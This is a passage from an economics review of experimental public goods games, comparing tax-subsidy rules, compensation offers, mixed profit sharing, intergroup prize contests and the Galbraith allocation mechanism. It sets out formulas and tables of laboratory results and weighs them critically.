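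The predicted gains could be large. In one treatment, which Bracht and colleagues later adapted, groups of four played the game from the table above with 50 units each and β = 2/3. Selfish players would give a total of 40 units without the rule and 120 with it, and each would earn 200 instead of 160. With full cooperation, each could earn at most 205.

Behaviour in public goods experiments rarely matches the equilibrium this closely. Several more elaborate mechanisms with equally good theoretical properties had produced disappointing results in the laboratory. The close match makes this rule easier to recommend, because a government can predict what a given rate will do.

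### Letting players subsidise one another

Falkinger's rule requires an authority that sets β and collects the charges. Hal Varian proposed an alternative, the compensation mechanism, in which the players set the subsidies themselves. Each player first makes a binding offer to pay the others for contributing. The players see the offers and then decide how much to give.

The idea is easiest to follow in a prisoner's dilemma, where two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Andreoni and Varian used these payoffs in 1999, with player 1's earnings first:

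| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 6, 7 | 0, 11 |
| Player 1 defects | 9, 0 | 3, 4 |

Player 1 gains 3 by defecting and player 2 gains 4, whatever the other does. If player 2 offers 4 for player 1's cooperation and player 1 offers 5 for player 2's, each does better by cooperating. They then earn 5 and 8, compared with 3 and 4 if both defect.

Cooperation roughly doubled in this experiment, although the reported figures differ. Bracht and colleagues summarise the result as a rise from one third of players to two thirds, while Charness, Fréchette and Qin (2005), in *Endogenous Transfers in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, report a rise from 26 to 50 percent.

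Charness and colleagues then tested the mechanism on three harder games with 144 participants in Santa Barbara. In these games, suitable offers make cooperation the best response to cooperation, but defection remains the best response to defection. Players still cooperated 43 to 68 percent of the time when they could make offers, and 11 to 18 percent when they could not. They were most likely to cooperate when the two offers were the same. Offers that brought the players' earnings from cooperation closer together also led to more cooperation than offers that moved them apart, so the effect of a payment seems to depend partly on how it divides the gains.

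In a public goods game with two players, player 1 offers to pay a share σ_1 of whatever player 2 contributes, and player 2 makes a similar offer, σ_2. Player 1 then has

e_1 − c_1 + σ_2c_1 − σ_1c_2

left to spend privately. She can enlarge the fund by contributing, at a cost of 1 − σ_2 per unit, or by paying for player 2's contributions, at a cost of σ_1 per unit. If one way is cheaper, somebody gains by changing an offer. The offers therefore settle where σ_1 + σ_2 = 1. In the game with 50 units each, the natural outcome is for both players to offer half, and the total contribution is then the efficient 40.

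### Comparing the two mechanisms

Bracht and colleagues tested both mechanisms in this game with 84 students at the University of Bristol. The students stayed in the same pairs for 20 rounds without a mechanism and then 20 with one. Twelve pairs had the Falkinger mechanism at β = 1/3, fifteen had it at β = 9/19, and fifteen had the compensation mechanism. The table gives the average total contribution of a pair.

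| Rounds | β = 1/3: before | β = 1/3: with rule | β = 9/19: before | β = 9/19: with rule | Compensation: before | Compensation: with offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 35.5 | 38.4 | 36.5 | 52.2 | 35.7 | 37.1 |
| 6–10 | 29.6 | 30.9 | 28.0 | 47.1 | 30.5 | 34.1 |
| 11–15 | 27.2 | 30.4 | 24.8 | 42.8 | 29.2 | 31.8 |
| 16–20 | 25.1 | 29.0 | 23.0 | 39.0 | 24.4 | 31.7 |
| Predicted | 20 | 30 | 20 | 38 | 20 | 40 |

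In the last five rounds, all three groups of pairs contributed significantly more than they had at the same stage without a mechanism. The increase was about 4 units at β = 1/3, 16 at β = 9/19 and 7 with compensation. Bracht and colleagues conclude that the Falkinger mechanism is the better of the two, because it raised contributions more at the higher rate and contributions ended close to the prediction at both rates.

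The higher rate clearly had a large effect, but the accuracy of the prediction is less certain. Contributions at β = 9/19 were still falling by about 4 units every five rounds when the experiment ended, so they might have dropped below 38 if it had continued. Contributions at β = 1/3 were much steadier, but the rule added only 4 units instead of the predicted 10, because pairs had already been giving more than selfish players would.

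Every pair also played the game without a mechanism first. Contributions often jump when a game restarts, even if the rules stay the same. No pairs played a second set of 20 rounds without a mechanism, so the size of this jump is unknown. The missing comparison matters most at β = 1/3, where the differences are small.

Players had little money at stake, since the difference between selfish play and full cooperation was worth about 12 pence each over 20 rounds. The pairs at β = 9/19 also gave more than the efficient 40 units for most of the game, so some of the rise in contributions did not benefit them.

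### Why players offered so little

Under the compensation mechanism, players should have offered to pay 50 percent of their partner's contribution, but they offered an average of 18.5 percent in the first ten rounds and 17.3 percent in the last ten. If both players offer 18 percent, selfish players contribute only about 24 units in total. The pairs contributed almost 32 in the last five rounds, which was generous given the offers they received, and they fell short of 40 because those offers were low.

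Complexity is a plausible reason. With the Falkinger mechanism, a player chooses one number and can see that contributing more brings a reward. With compensation, she first has to work out how her partner will respond to an offer and how her own contribution should then change. For example, if her partner offers nothing, a player who offers 30 percent can raise her earnings from 140 to about 144, but only if her partner doubles his contribution and she cuts hers from 10 units to about 4. The gain is small, and few people would see it without a lot of practice.

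Bracht and colleagues suggest that more rounds might help, but there is little support for this because offers did not rise over 20 rounds. Players may have needed to try much larger offers to learn that these were profitable.

Another explanation that Bracht and colleagues consider is crowding out, in which an outside rule may weaken people's own motives for cooperating. On this view, compensation made people less willing to give without providing a strong enough incentive to make up for it. They call the Falkinger mechanism a "coercion" solution, because players cannot escape it, and compensation a "liberal" one, because players can carry on as before without losing by it. However, pairs gave about 7 units more than selfish players would have at the subsidies on offer, compared with about 4 units more without a mechanism. If compensation had crowded out generosity, that margin should have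 shrunk.

Differences in how players learn may also matter. Economists have found that behaviour tends to converge in supermodular games, where a higher choice by one player makes higher choices more attractive to the others. Bracht and colleagues describe the Falkinger mechanism as close to this kind of game and suspect that the compensation mechanism is not.

The description does not fit their own experiment very well. For each extra unit a partner gives, a selfish player should give 0.5 units less at β = 1/3 and 0.9 less at β = 9/19. Contributions can still converge when players respond this way, but more slowly at the higher rate. Players also lose less from mistakes as β rises. A player who gives 10 units too many loses 5 points without a rule, 2.2 at β = 1/3 and 1.4 at β = 9/19. Players who began generously at the higher rate therefore had little reason to stop, which would explain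 why contributions there took so long to fall.

### What the authority has to know

Falkinger's rule requires little information about preferences, but it requires accurate information about contributions. A club can check who has paid a subscription, but a team may find it much harder to measure effort, and its members will then concentrate on whatever the rule counts. Compensation has the same weakness, because players can only pay for contributions they can verify. A flat tax avoids this problem if the authority can observe earnings.

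The authority must also be able to collect money from people who would rather not pay. Under the compensation mechanism, it only has to enforce promises the players have made, so that mechanism is better suited to countries or firms with no government above them, provided they can write binding contracts.

### When members want different amounts

An authority that can see contributions may still not know why someone gave little. The person may be free riding, or may value the fund so little that the group is better off if she gives less. *Sustaining cooperation in heterogeneous groups* (Robbett, 2016) tested the Falkinger mechanism in groups whose members valued the fund differently.

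Each group had two "High Demanders" and one "Low Demander", though the players saw neutral labels. Each player had 4 tokens. Selfish High Demanders would give 2 tokens each and a selfish Low Demander none, for a total of 4. The group earned most if the High Demanders gave 4 each and the Low Demander gave 2, for a total of 10. Both types would earn 50 points a round if everyone was selfish, and 80 if everyone did what was best for the group.

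Robbett compared the Falkinger mechanism with costly punishment and with online discussion before each round. Groups played for ten rounds. In one experiment, 153 students in New York did not know the other group members' types, while in another, 120 students at Middlebury College knew them.

| Added to the basic game | Average total, types hidden | Average total, types visible |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.0 | 6.9 |
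| Punishment | 5.4 | 7.4 |
| Discussion, but players may not reveal their types | 6.5 | — |
| Unrestricted discussion | 8.2 | 9.4 |
| Falkinger mechanism | 9.1 | 9.4 |

Punishment had no significant effect on total contributions. When types were hidden, a player who gave 2 tokens could be a generous Low Demander or a selfish High Demander, and the others rarely punished either type. The Falkinger mechanism avoids this problem because no one has to judge motives. It pays a player 6 points for every token they give above the others' average and takes 6 for every token below it, which is enough to make each type choose what is best for the group.

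The rule penalizes Low Demanders even when everyone gives the efficient amount. In each such round, the Low Demander gives 2 tokens fewer than the others' average and pays 12 points, while each High Demander receives 6. The Low Demander therefore earns 68 points and each High Demander earns 86, instead of 80 each.

Unrestricted discussion raised contributions by a similar amount without these transfers, and contributions did not differ significantly from those under the Falkinger mechanism in either experiment. Nearly all players told the truth about their types, even though they could have lied. For a small group that can talk, the mechanism therefore seems to add inequality with little or no extra cooperation. The comparison is weaker evidence about large groups, which cannot rely on a conversation among three people.

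### When members have different endowments

Unequal endowments cause a similar problem in the linear game. Suppose two players have 30 units and two have 10, with m = 0.4 and β = 0.7. Selfish players all contribute everything, but the poor still give less than average, so each poor player pays 9.3 units out of their income from the fund and each rich player receives 9.3. The poor end up with 22.7 units each and the rich with 41.3. Without the rule, the same contributions would have earned everyone 32.

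The poor still earn more than the 10 units they would have if nobody contributed, and the Gini coefficient is 0.15 for earnings, compared with 0.25 for endowments. But the gap between rich and poor is 18.7 units, almost as large as the initial gap of 20. As β approaches (n − 1)/n, the gap returns to its original size, because each player then pays an equal share of the total contributions.

The rule would probably move money from the poor to the rich even if it did not change how much people contributed. At this degree of inequality, Suchon and Théroude's estimates imply that a poor player contributes 5.3 units and a rich one 12.3. The rule would therefore charge the poor and reward the rich, although the poor had contributed a larger share of their endowments.

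Players may not accept unequal payments. In a public goods experiment, Gangadharan, Nikiforakis and Villeval (2015, *Normative conflict and the limits of self-governance in heterogeneous populations*) found evidence that concern for equality can limit what a mechanism achieves when efficiency and equality conflict. Robbett's groups contributed nearly the efficient amount despite unequal payments, but their members started with equal endowments, and ten rounds may be too few for resentment to build.

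One remedy is to measure contributions relative to endowments. If E is the group's total endowment, the group contributes a share C/E of its money, and a player who gave the same share would contribute e_iC/E. The rule could pay her

β(c_i − e_iC/E)

These payments also add up to zero. With Suchon and Théroude's shares, the group contributes 44 percent of its money, so each rich player pays for contributing less than 13.2 units and each poor player receives money for contributing more than 4.4. If everyone contributes everything, nobody is charged and all four players earn 32.

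This version needs a higher rate. By giving more, a player also raises the group's share, against which the rule measures her. Contributing one more unit therefore earns her only β(1 − e_i/E), and it pays when

β(1 − e_i/E) > 1 − m

In the example, β must be above 0.69 to make the poor contribute and above 0.96 to make the rich contribute. If β cannot exceed 1, the rule can make a player contribute only if she holds less than a fraction m of the group's money. The same limit applies to voluntary cooperation in games with no known last round.

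Measuring shares also gives up an advantage of Falkinger's original rule, because the authority has to know what everyone started with. People with large endowments have a reason to hide them. A player who earns more and keeps the money faces a higher charge because her expected contribution is higher. That charge grows as the group cooperates more.

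## Dividing the common fund equally, by contribution, or by a mixture

The tax-subsidy rule moves money between players after the common fund is divided. A group can create the same incentive by changing how it divides the fund instead. Partnerships and cooperatives face this choice when they decide how much a member's share of the profit should depend on their contribution.

In the standard game, the fund pays out RC in equal parts, whatever each player contributed. This is equal sharing. Under proportional sharing, a player who made a quarter of the contributions takes a quarter of the fund, so she gets back R units for every unit she gave. Mixed sharing divides a share α of the fund in proportion to contributions and the rest equally. Player i then earns

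π_i = e_i − c_i + (1 − α)RC/n + αRc_i

The payments add up to RC for any value of α, so the rule has a balanced budget.

### How much of the fund has to follow contributions

Contributing one more unit changes a player's earnings by

(1 − α)m + αR − 1

This is positive when

α > (1 − m)/(R − m)

In a group of four with m = 0.4, the threshold is 0.5. If player 1 gives 20 units and nobody else gives anything, the fund pays out 32. Player 1 gets back 8 units under equal sharing and all 32 under proportional sharing. If α is 0.5, she receives 16 units as the only contributor plus a quarter of the other 16, for a total of 20, the same amount she gave.

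This threshold always equals the lowest flat tax rate at which contributing pays, divided by R, so when a group grows, both rise by the same percentage. If R stays at 1.6, the threshold for α is 0.58 for ten players and 0.62 for a hundred. It never exceeds 1/R, or 0.625, because at that value the proportional part alone repays a contributed unit, regardless of group size. Even a very large group can therefore divide more than a third of the fund equally and still make contributing pay.

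A larger α strengthens the incentive but makes earnings less equal. If everyone contributes everything, the difference between two players' earnings is αR times the difference between their endowments, and the Gini coefficient of earnings is α times that of endowments. Under fully proportional sharing, every player ends with R times her endowment, so the Gini coefficient stays the same while the gap in units grows.

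### Why a cooperative might mix the two

Balafoutas, Kocher and colleagues (2010), in *Equality, Equity and Incentives*, trace mixed sharing to Amartya Sen's 1966 model of cooperatives. In the model, each further unit of work adds less to output than the one before. Members then work too little under equal sharing, unless they care a great deal about one another, and too much under proportional sharing.

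To see the second problem, suppose four members contribute a total of C units of work, each unit costs its contributor 1, and the fund pays out 10√C.

| α | Total contributed | Fund pays out | Left after the cost of contributing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 12.5 | 10.9 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 1 | 76.6 | 87.5 | 10.9 |

When the four members have contributed 25 units, one more unit adds only 1 to the fund, but the average return is 2 per unit. So under proportional sharing, a member who contributes more gains partly by taking a larger share of what the others produced. In this example, all four members do this and end up no better off than under equal sharing.

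The best mixture is easy to find when the members are alike. Let F be the fund's value and F′ the amount that the last unit adds to it. One more unit earns its contributor

F′/n + α[(n − 1)/n](F/C)

and it earns the group F′. The two are equal when α = CF′/F, which is the percentage by which the fund grows when contributions rise by 1 percent. In the example this is 0.5, whatever the size of the group.

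In the linear game, the fund grows in proportion to contributions, so proportional sharing cannot lead players to contribute too much. But sharing does not need to be fully proportional, because selfish players contribute everything at any α above the threshold. A group that wants full cooperation with the least inequality should therefore choose an α just above the threshold.

### Three players with unequal endowments

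Balafoutas and colleagues tested this prediction with 144 undergraduates, who played in fixed groups of three for 15 rounds. In every round, the players in each group received 5, 10 and 15 tokens. R was 2, so m was two-thirds, and α could take any value from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. A player earns more by contributing once α exceeds 0.25.

| α | Selfish players contribute | Earnings of players with 5, 10 and 15 | Gini |
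|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | Nothing | 5, 10, 15 | 0.22 |
| 0.3 | Everything | 17, 20, 23 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | Everything | 15, 20, 25 | 0.11 |
| 1 | Everything | 10, 20, 30 | 0.22 |

When α is 0.3 or higher, selfish players earn 60 tokens in total, and α only determines how they split them. The poor player earns the most when α is 0.3, and the rich player when it is 1. The middle player earns 20 either way, because her endowment equals the group's average. Balafoutas and colleagues chose the endowments so that she would have no personal stake in the division.

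In half of the groups, the players voted on α before every round. Each player named a value, and the median applied. In the other half, the experimenters imposed α, copying the values from a voting group without telling the players where they came from. The experimenters also assigned endowments at random in some groups, while in others the player with the best score in a 20-minute general knowledge quiz received 15 tokens and the player with the worst received 5. Each of the four combinations had 12 groups.

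### Contributions rose gradually with α

| α | Voted, earned endowments | Voted, random endowments | Imposed, earned endowments | Imposed, random endowments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 43% | 61% | 35% | 71% |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 78% | 80% | 64% | 78% |
| 0.7 to 1 | 92% | 92% | 91% | 94% |
| All rounds | 86% | 87% | 83% | 88% |

Over all rounds, players contributed 83 to 88 percent of their endowments. Selfish players would have contributed about 87.5 percent, but the figures are close only because players gave a good deal when contributing did not pay and held some money back when it did. A statistical model in which contributions rise steadily with α fitted the data better than one in which they jump at α = 0.25. Players at all three endowment levels behaved this way, so Balafoutas and colleagues attribute the pattern to imperfect reasoning about incentives, not to views about inequality.

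Small stakes were probably part of the reason. At α = 0.3, contributing a token earns the giver a net gain of only 0.07. A rich player can protest against the division by keeping all 15 of her tokens. If the others give everything, she then earns 22 instead of 23, while her partners' earnings fall from 17 and 20 to 10 and 13.

Because contributions rise gradually with α, there is again a trade-off between total earnings and equality, which selfish players would not face. Suppose everyone gives 75 percent of their endowment at α = 0.3 and 93 percent at α = 1, roughly the averages in the table. The three players then earn 14, 17.5 and 21 tokens at α = 0.3, and about 10, 19 and 29 at α = 1. The group earns about a tenth less at α = 0.3, but the poorest player earns about 4 tokens more.

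### Earned endowments and the rich players' reaction

Under egalitarian rules, players who had earned their endowments cooperated less than players who had received them at random. The gap was largest when the experimenters imposed an α of 0.2 or less, with contributions at 35 percent for earned endowments and 71 percent for random ones. When α fell below 0.8, groups with earned endowments also reduced their contributions by about 12 percentage points more than groups with random endowments. At high values of α, the source of the endowments made little difference.

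Balafoutas and colleagues had expected rich players to withhold money strategically. A rich player who gave less when α was only moderately high might persuade the middle player to vote for a higher α. If this was the motive, rich players should have withheld more when the group voted on α than when the experimenters imposed it, because withholding could not change an imposed α.

At values of α from 0.3 to 0.7, rich players gave more in groups that voted on α than in groups that did not, and the difference came entirely from groups with earned endowments. Over all rounds, rich players who had earned their endowments gave 89 percent when the group voted and 79 percent when it did not. With random endowments, they gave 87 percent in both cases. Balafoutas and colleagues therefore suspect that the rich were reacting to a division they thought unfair. Rich players may have found a low α easier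 to accept when their own group had chosen it.

There is weak evidence that poor players contributed at low values of α to influence votes, by showing the others that cooperation does not depend on a high α. With random endowments, poor players gave more at values of α up to 0.5 when the group voted than when the experimenters imposed the value. But the difference disappears when the groups with earned endowments are included. The comparison also covers values from 0.3 to 0.5, where contributing is already profitable, so some of the extra giving may not have been a sacrifice.

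These tests treat decisions in different rounds as independent, although the players in a group respond to one another. With 12 groups per combination, the differences are less certain than the reported significance levels suggest.

### How players voted on the division

| Endowment | Votes for 0 to 0.2 | Votes for 0.3 to 0.9 | Votes for 1 | Average vote, earned endowments | Average vote, random endowments |
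|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63% | 24% | 12% | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 16% | 33% | 51% | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| 15 | 4% | 14% | 82% | 0.95 | 0.90 |

Most votes followed self-interest. Rich players overwhelmingly chose fully proportional sharing, and poor players mostly chose values close to equal sharing. However, only 2 of the 360 votes by poor players were for 0.3, the value that would earn them the most among selfish partners, and more than half were for 0. Voting below 0.3 carried little risk, because the median vote set the rule and the other two players usually wanted a much higher value.

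The middle players' votes are harder to explain. If everyone contributed everything, α would not affect a middle player's earnings, so one with even a slight dislike of inequality would choose α = 0.3. Only 7 of the middle players' 360 votes were for 0.3, while 184 were for 1. They had a selfish reason to prefer a high α if it made the others contribute more. When everyone gives the same share s of their endowment, a middle player earns 10 + 10s tokens whatever α is, so a rise in contributions from 78 to 92 percent earns her 1.4 more tokens.

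That explanation has a weakness. When Balafoutas and colleagues estimated how votes changed with α's earlier effect on the other members' contributions, they found the expected response among rich players but no significant one among middle players. Middle players may have understood that stronger incentives produce more cooperation without tracking how strongly their own partners reacted.

Views about fairness affected some votes. Poor players voted for a more proportional division when the quiz had decided the endowments, even though it cost them money. Rich players were slightly more willing to vote for values below 1 when chance had decided them. Middle players, by contrast, favoured more equality when endowments were earned. Balafoutas and colleagues wonder whether some of these runners-up thought they had only just missed first place through bad luck.

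Before the game, each participant made 24 choices about dividing money with another person. Those who chose more cooperatively voted for lower values of α. Women also voted for lower values than men, but this difference disappeared once the analysis controlled for cooperativeness. Women and cooperative participants contributed more than others when α was low, and their contributions changed less as α rose.

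Groups chose values averaging about 0.78. With full contribution, this average makes the Gini coefficient of earnings 22 percent lower than that of endowments, which is the reduction Balafoutas and colleagues report. They consider this similar to the redistribution in modern industrial countries. The comparison is loose, because the middle voter in most countries earns less than the average and would gain from more redistribution. The gap between the richest and poorest players still grows, from 10 tokens to nearly 16, because the fund doubles all contributions.

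The 2013 published version of *Equality, equity and incentives*, by Balafoutas, Kocher and colleagues, again concludes that earned endowments reduce both cooperation and support for redistribution.

### The same incentive from three rules

Mixed sharing, the flat tax and the tax-subsidy rule look different but change the incentive to contribute in the same way. With c̄ for the group's average contribution, the mixed-sharing formula becomes

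π_i = e_i − c_i + mC + αR(c_i − c̄)

The first three terms are a player's earnings in the standard game. The last term raises her earnings if she contributes more than average and lowers them if she contributes less. All three rules add a term of the form k(c_i − c̄), but they set k differently.

| Rule | k | Anything else added to earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Flat tax at rate t | t | t × (average endowment − own endowment) |
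| Tax-subsidy rule at rate β | βn/(n − 1) | Nothing |
| Mixed sharing with share α | αR | Nothing |

The tax-subsidy rule needs the factor n/(n − 1) because it compares a player only with the others. Under each of the rules, contributing one more unit changes a player's earnings by m − 1 + k(n − 1)/n. The extra term in the flat tax is its lump-sum transfer from rich to poor, which does not affect this incentive.

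In Balafoutas and colleagues' groups, contributing increases a player's own earnings when k is above 0.5. The threshold is therefore 0.25 for α, one-third for β and 0.5 for the tax rate t. When k is 0.6, α = 0.3, β = 0.4 and t = 0.6.

| What players with 5, 10 and 15 contribute | No rule | α = 0.3 or β = 0.4 | t = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5, 10, 15 | 5, 10, 15 | 8, 10, 12 |
| Half of their endowments | 12.5, 15, 17.5 | 11, 15, 19 | 14, 15, 16 |
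| Everything | 20, 20, 20 | 17, 20, 23 | 20, 20, 20 |

When all players contribute their full endowments, the poor player loses 3 tokens under both mixed sharing and the tax-subsidy rule for contributing 5 less than average, and the rich player gains 3. The flat tax includes the same transfer, but it also moves 3 tokens from the rich player to the poor player because their endowments differ. These transfers cancel out, so everyone earns 20 tokens under the flat tax.

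The difference is largest when cooperation is incomplete. If all three players give half, mixed sharing widens the gap between the richest and the poorest from 5 tokens to 8, while the tax narrows it to 2. If nobody contributes, there is no fund to divide, so mixed sharing leaves the initial inequality unchanged, but the tax still reduces it. Among people who calculate as selfish players do, the tax therefore produces the same cooperation with less inequality.

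It can do so only if the authority can observe and tax the money that players keep. A state may be able to do this with incomes. A partnership can usually rewrite its profit-sharing formula, but it has no claim on what its members earn elsewhere or on the free time they gain by working less. Mixed sharing and the tax-subsidy rule work without that information if the group can measure each member's contribution.

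Taxing only the payments from the fund has very different results. Under equal sharing, such a tax has no effect, but if the fund pays in proportion to contributions, taxing the payments at rate τ and dividing the revenue equally among members is equivalent to mixed sharing with α = 1 − τ, so raising the tax weakens the incentive to contribute. In the group with endowments of 5, 10 and 15, contributing is no longer profitable once τ exceeds 75 percent.

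Mixed sharing can also raise k higher than the tax can. Fully proportional sharing sets k equal to R, which is 2 in this group, whereas even a tax of 100 percent sets it at 1. Selfish players don't need such a strong incentive, but the experiment's participants contributed most when α was high.

The three rules are equivalent in money terms, but people may react differently to a charge, a tax and a smaller share of the profit even when the amounts are identical. Balafoutas and colleagues tested only the smaller share. They found that players responded to how an unequal endowment arose and to who chose α, which is a reason to doubt that three rules with the same k would always lead to the same contributions.

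### Dividing a prize between the members of a winning group

Groups sometimes compete for outside money, such as a grant or a bonus for the best department, and the winners then have to divide it. Amaldoss, Meyer and colleagues, in *Collaborating to Compete*, studied equal and proportional division among firms whose alliance had won a market. Gunnthorsdottir and Rapoport (2001), in *Egalitarian vs. Proportional Profit Sharing Rules in Multi-Level Collective Action Problems*, extended the comparison to the linear public goods game. They published the work in 2006 as *Embedding social dilemmas in intergroup competition reduces free-riding*.

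Forty-eight students at the University of Arizona played 80 rounds in groups of four that changed every round. Each player had 50 tokens and m was 0.5. Sixteen students played the standard game. For the other 32, two groups at a time competed for a prize of 208 tokens, and a group's chance of winning equalled its share of the two groups' combined contributions. The winning group divided the prize equally for half of these students, and in proportion to its members' contributions for the other half. The common fund always paid everyone equally, so adding the proportional prize created another kind of mixture.

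If S is the prize and N the number of players in both groups together, selfish players contribute

S / [N²(1 − m)]

under equal division of the prize, and N − 1 times as much under proportional division. With eight players, these amounts are 6.5 and 45.5 tokens. The difference is so large because proportional division removes the benefit of riding on one's own group. A player's chance of winning, multiplied by her share of the prize if her group wins, comes to Sc_i divided by the contributions of all eight players. Her teammates' contributions then reduce her expected prize exactly as her opponents' do.

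Players contributed an average of 13.6 tokens in the standard game, 24.5 with equal division of the prize and 39.3 with proportional division. In the last ten rounds, the averages were 8.7, 21.1 and 40.1, respectively. Proportional division therefore stopped the usual decline, and contributions under it stayed fairly close to the prediction. Contributions under equal division remained more than three times as high as predicted.

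Players changed groups within a session, so everyone in it could influence everyone else. Gunnthorsdottir and Rapoport point out that, strictly speaking, they had only one independent observation for each version. *Public Good Provision in Inter-team Conflicts* (Kugler, Rapoport and Pazy, 2010) reports two further experiments, with three sessions for each rule. In one, 96 students played in teams of three against teams of five, with 40 tokens each and m = 0.5. In the other, 108 students played in sets of three teams of three, with 50 tokens each and m = 0.4.

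| Player's team | Equal division: predicted | Equal division: actual | Proportional division: predicted | Proportional division: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four, against four | 6.5 | 24.5 | 45.5 | 39.3 |
| Three, against five | 7.8 | 16.8 | 32.8 | 25.0 |
| Five, against three | 2.8 | 17.4 | 32.8 | 31.2 |
| Three, against two other teams of three | 7.4 | 25.7 | 29.6 | 32.7 |

Proportional division raised contributions in every case, but by less than predicted, mainly because people contributed so much under equal division. Some of them may have enjoyed winning for its own sake. *Coopetition in group contest*, by Kiss, Rosa-Garcia and Zhukova (2019), cites a review of 30 contest experiments in which the median overspending was 72 percent. In their own experiment, the prize was the only return on contributions, and one version of the rule gave the largest share of it to the winners who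 had contributed least. Under that version, each player did best by contributing nothing. People still contributed, but much less than under equal division.

High contributions do not always benefit the groups in such contests. In Kiss and colleagues' game, contributions only shift the chances of winning a fixed prize, so the groups together would earn most by giving nothing. In the two Arizona studies, contributions also fed a common fund that multiplied them. In Gunnthorsdottir and Rapoport's experiment, the extra contributions relative to the standard game created about 87 tokens a round for each pair of competing groups under equal division and about 206 under proportional division. These gains exclude the prize, which only moves money from the sponsor to the winners.

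The division rule's effect on earnings depends on how productive the fund is. In the contest between unequal teams, members of the smaller team earned about 81 points a round with proportional division and 70 with equal division, while members of the larger team earned 99 and 77. The standard deviation of earnings between players was about twice as large under proportional division. All players had the same endowment, so initial differences in wealth cannot explain the inequality that came with greater cooperation.

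Neither effect appeared with three teams. Each unit contributed there added only 0.2 to the team's combined earnings, so the 7 extra units that each player gave on average under proportional division raised average earnings by 1.4. Average earnings were 76.5 with proportional division and 75.1 without it, an insignificant difference, and the spread of earnings was slightly smaller with it.

Proportional division requires someone to observe each member's contribution, while a sponsor who divides a prize equally needs to know only the team totals. Gunnthorsdottir and Rapoport warn that monitoring individuals can be impossible or too expensive, and none of the three experiments charged the players for it. Someone must also supply the prize, so this kind of competition does not have a balanced budget. *A new solution for the moral hazard problem in team production* (Guillen, Merrett and Slonim,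 2013) proposes having the lowest-contributing team pay the prize to the highest-contributing team.

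## Letting members decide who receives the money

Proportional sharing requires measuring each person's contribution. When an employer cannot do this, the group's members may be able to. Falvey, Lane and Luckraz (2022), in *On a mechanism that improves efficiency and reduces inequality*, cite a survey in which most workers believed they could detect shirking by co-workers. A group can use this knowledge by letting its members decide who receives the money after they have seen what each person contributed.

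People who divide money may favour themselves. In some experiments that Falvey and colleagues review, a team leader both contributed to the fund and divided it. Contributions rose, but the leader's self-interest could keep the group from full efficiency.

### A ballot that leaves out the voter

The economist John Kenneth Galbraith described a way around this problem in *The Great Crash 1929*. At the National City Bank in the 1920s, each officer filled in a ballot proposing how to divide the bonus pool among the other officers. The average of the ballots guided the payments. *Fair share and social efficiency* (Dong, Falvey and Luckraz, 2019) turned the idea into a rule for public goods games called the Galbraith mechanism.

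The game has two stages. Players first contribute as usual, and the experimenter multiplies the total by R. Everyone then sees all the contributions, and each player divides one nth of the fund among the others. If d_ji is the fraction of player j's part that goes to player i, then player i earns

π_i = e_i − c_i + p_iRC, where p_i = (1/n) Σ d_ji

and the sum runs over the other players. The budget balances because the players together hand out the whole fund.

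A player's own earnings do not depend on how she allocates the money, so a selfish player has no reason to prefer rewarding high contributors over treating everyone alike or allocating at random. Every possible allocation is therefore an equilibrium of the second stage, and the theory cannot predict which one players will choose. Players can also act on their sense of fairness without reducing their earnings.

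Suppose they allocate in proportion to contributions. In a group of three, player i's share of the fund is then

p_i = (1/3)[c_i/(c_i + c_j) + c_i/(c_i + c_k)]

The table shows the effect when each player has 20 units, R is 1.6 and players 2 and 3 contribute everything.

| Player 1 contributes | Equal sharing: player 1 earns | Equal sharing: each other player earns | Galbraith mechanism: player 1 earns | Galbraith mechanism: each other player earns |
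|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 10 | 36.7 | 26.7 | 27.8 | 31.1 |
| 0 | 41.3 | 21.3 | 20 | 32 |

With this allocation pattern, full contribution is an equilibrium if R is at least 1.2. Cooperation is harder to start when nobody else contributes, because a player who contributes alone has to give away her own third of the fund. She receives only the other two-thirds, so she gains only if R is above 1.5. When R is between 1.2 and 1.5, selfish players may end up contributing either everything or nothing.

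In a group of n, the lone contributor gets back all but 1/n of the fund, so R only has to exceed n/(n − 1) for contributing to be profitable. This threshold falls as the group grows, whereas the flat tax needed to make contributing profitable rises with group size if R stays the same. However, members of a large group may find it hard to track everyone's contributions.

Dong and colleagues tested the mechanism in groups of three with equal endowments. Participants mostly rewarded relative contributions. According to Falvey and colleagues, about half of the allocations were exactly proportional to contributions, and 71 percent were within 5 percentage points of proportional. With the mechanism, contributions averaged 80 percent of endowments over all rounds and 92 percent in the final round, when 83 percent of players gave everything. Contributions rose less when R was 1.2, where giving nothing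 is also an equilibrium.

### Unequal endowments and two ideas of a fair reward

When endowments differ, players can allocate money "in proportion to contributions" by comparing either the amounts that others gave or the share of their endowment that each gave. With endowments of 14, 8 and 2, R at 2.2 and full contributions, the three players earn about 26.6, 20.5 and 5.7 units if everyone allocates by amount, and 17.6 each if everyone allocates by share.

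Allocating by share makes earnings more equal, but it gives the rich player less reason to contribute. When all three players give everything, each receives a third of the fund, or 8R units. A rich player who gives nothing receives nothing and keeps 14 units. Full contribution therefore requires R to be at least 1.75, compared with 1.5 if the rich player has only 12 of the group's 24 units. As in voluntary cooperation with no known last round, no player can hold more than a fraction m of the group's money if full contribution is to hold.

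Falvey and colleagues ran the experiment with 324 students at two Chinese universities. The computer formed new groups of three every round and decided by chance who would be rich, middle or poor. After five rounds of equal sharing, most participants played ten rounds with the Galbraith mechanism, while the control groups continued with equal sharing. Endowments in those ten rounds were 12, 8 and 4 under low inequality and 14, 8 and 2 under high inequality. The control groups had the highest value of R, which made it harder for the mechanism to outperform equal sharing.

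The average contributions of rich, middle and poor players imply these shares of the group's money:

| Rule | R | Low inequality, ten rounds | Low inequality, last round | High inequality, ten rounds | High inequality, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sharing | 2.2 | 25% | 18% | 21% | 15% |
| Galbraith mechanism | 2.2 | 74% | 88% | 79% | 94% |
| Galbraith mechanism | 1.8 | 81% | 97% | 53% | 67% |
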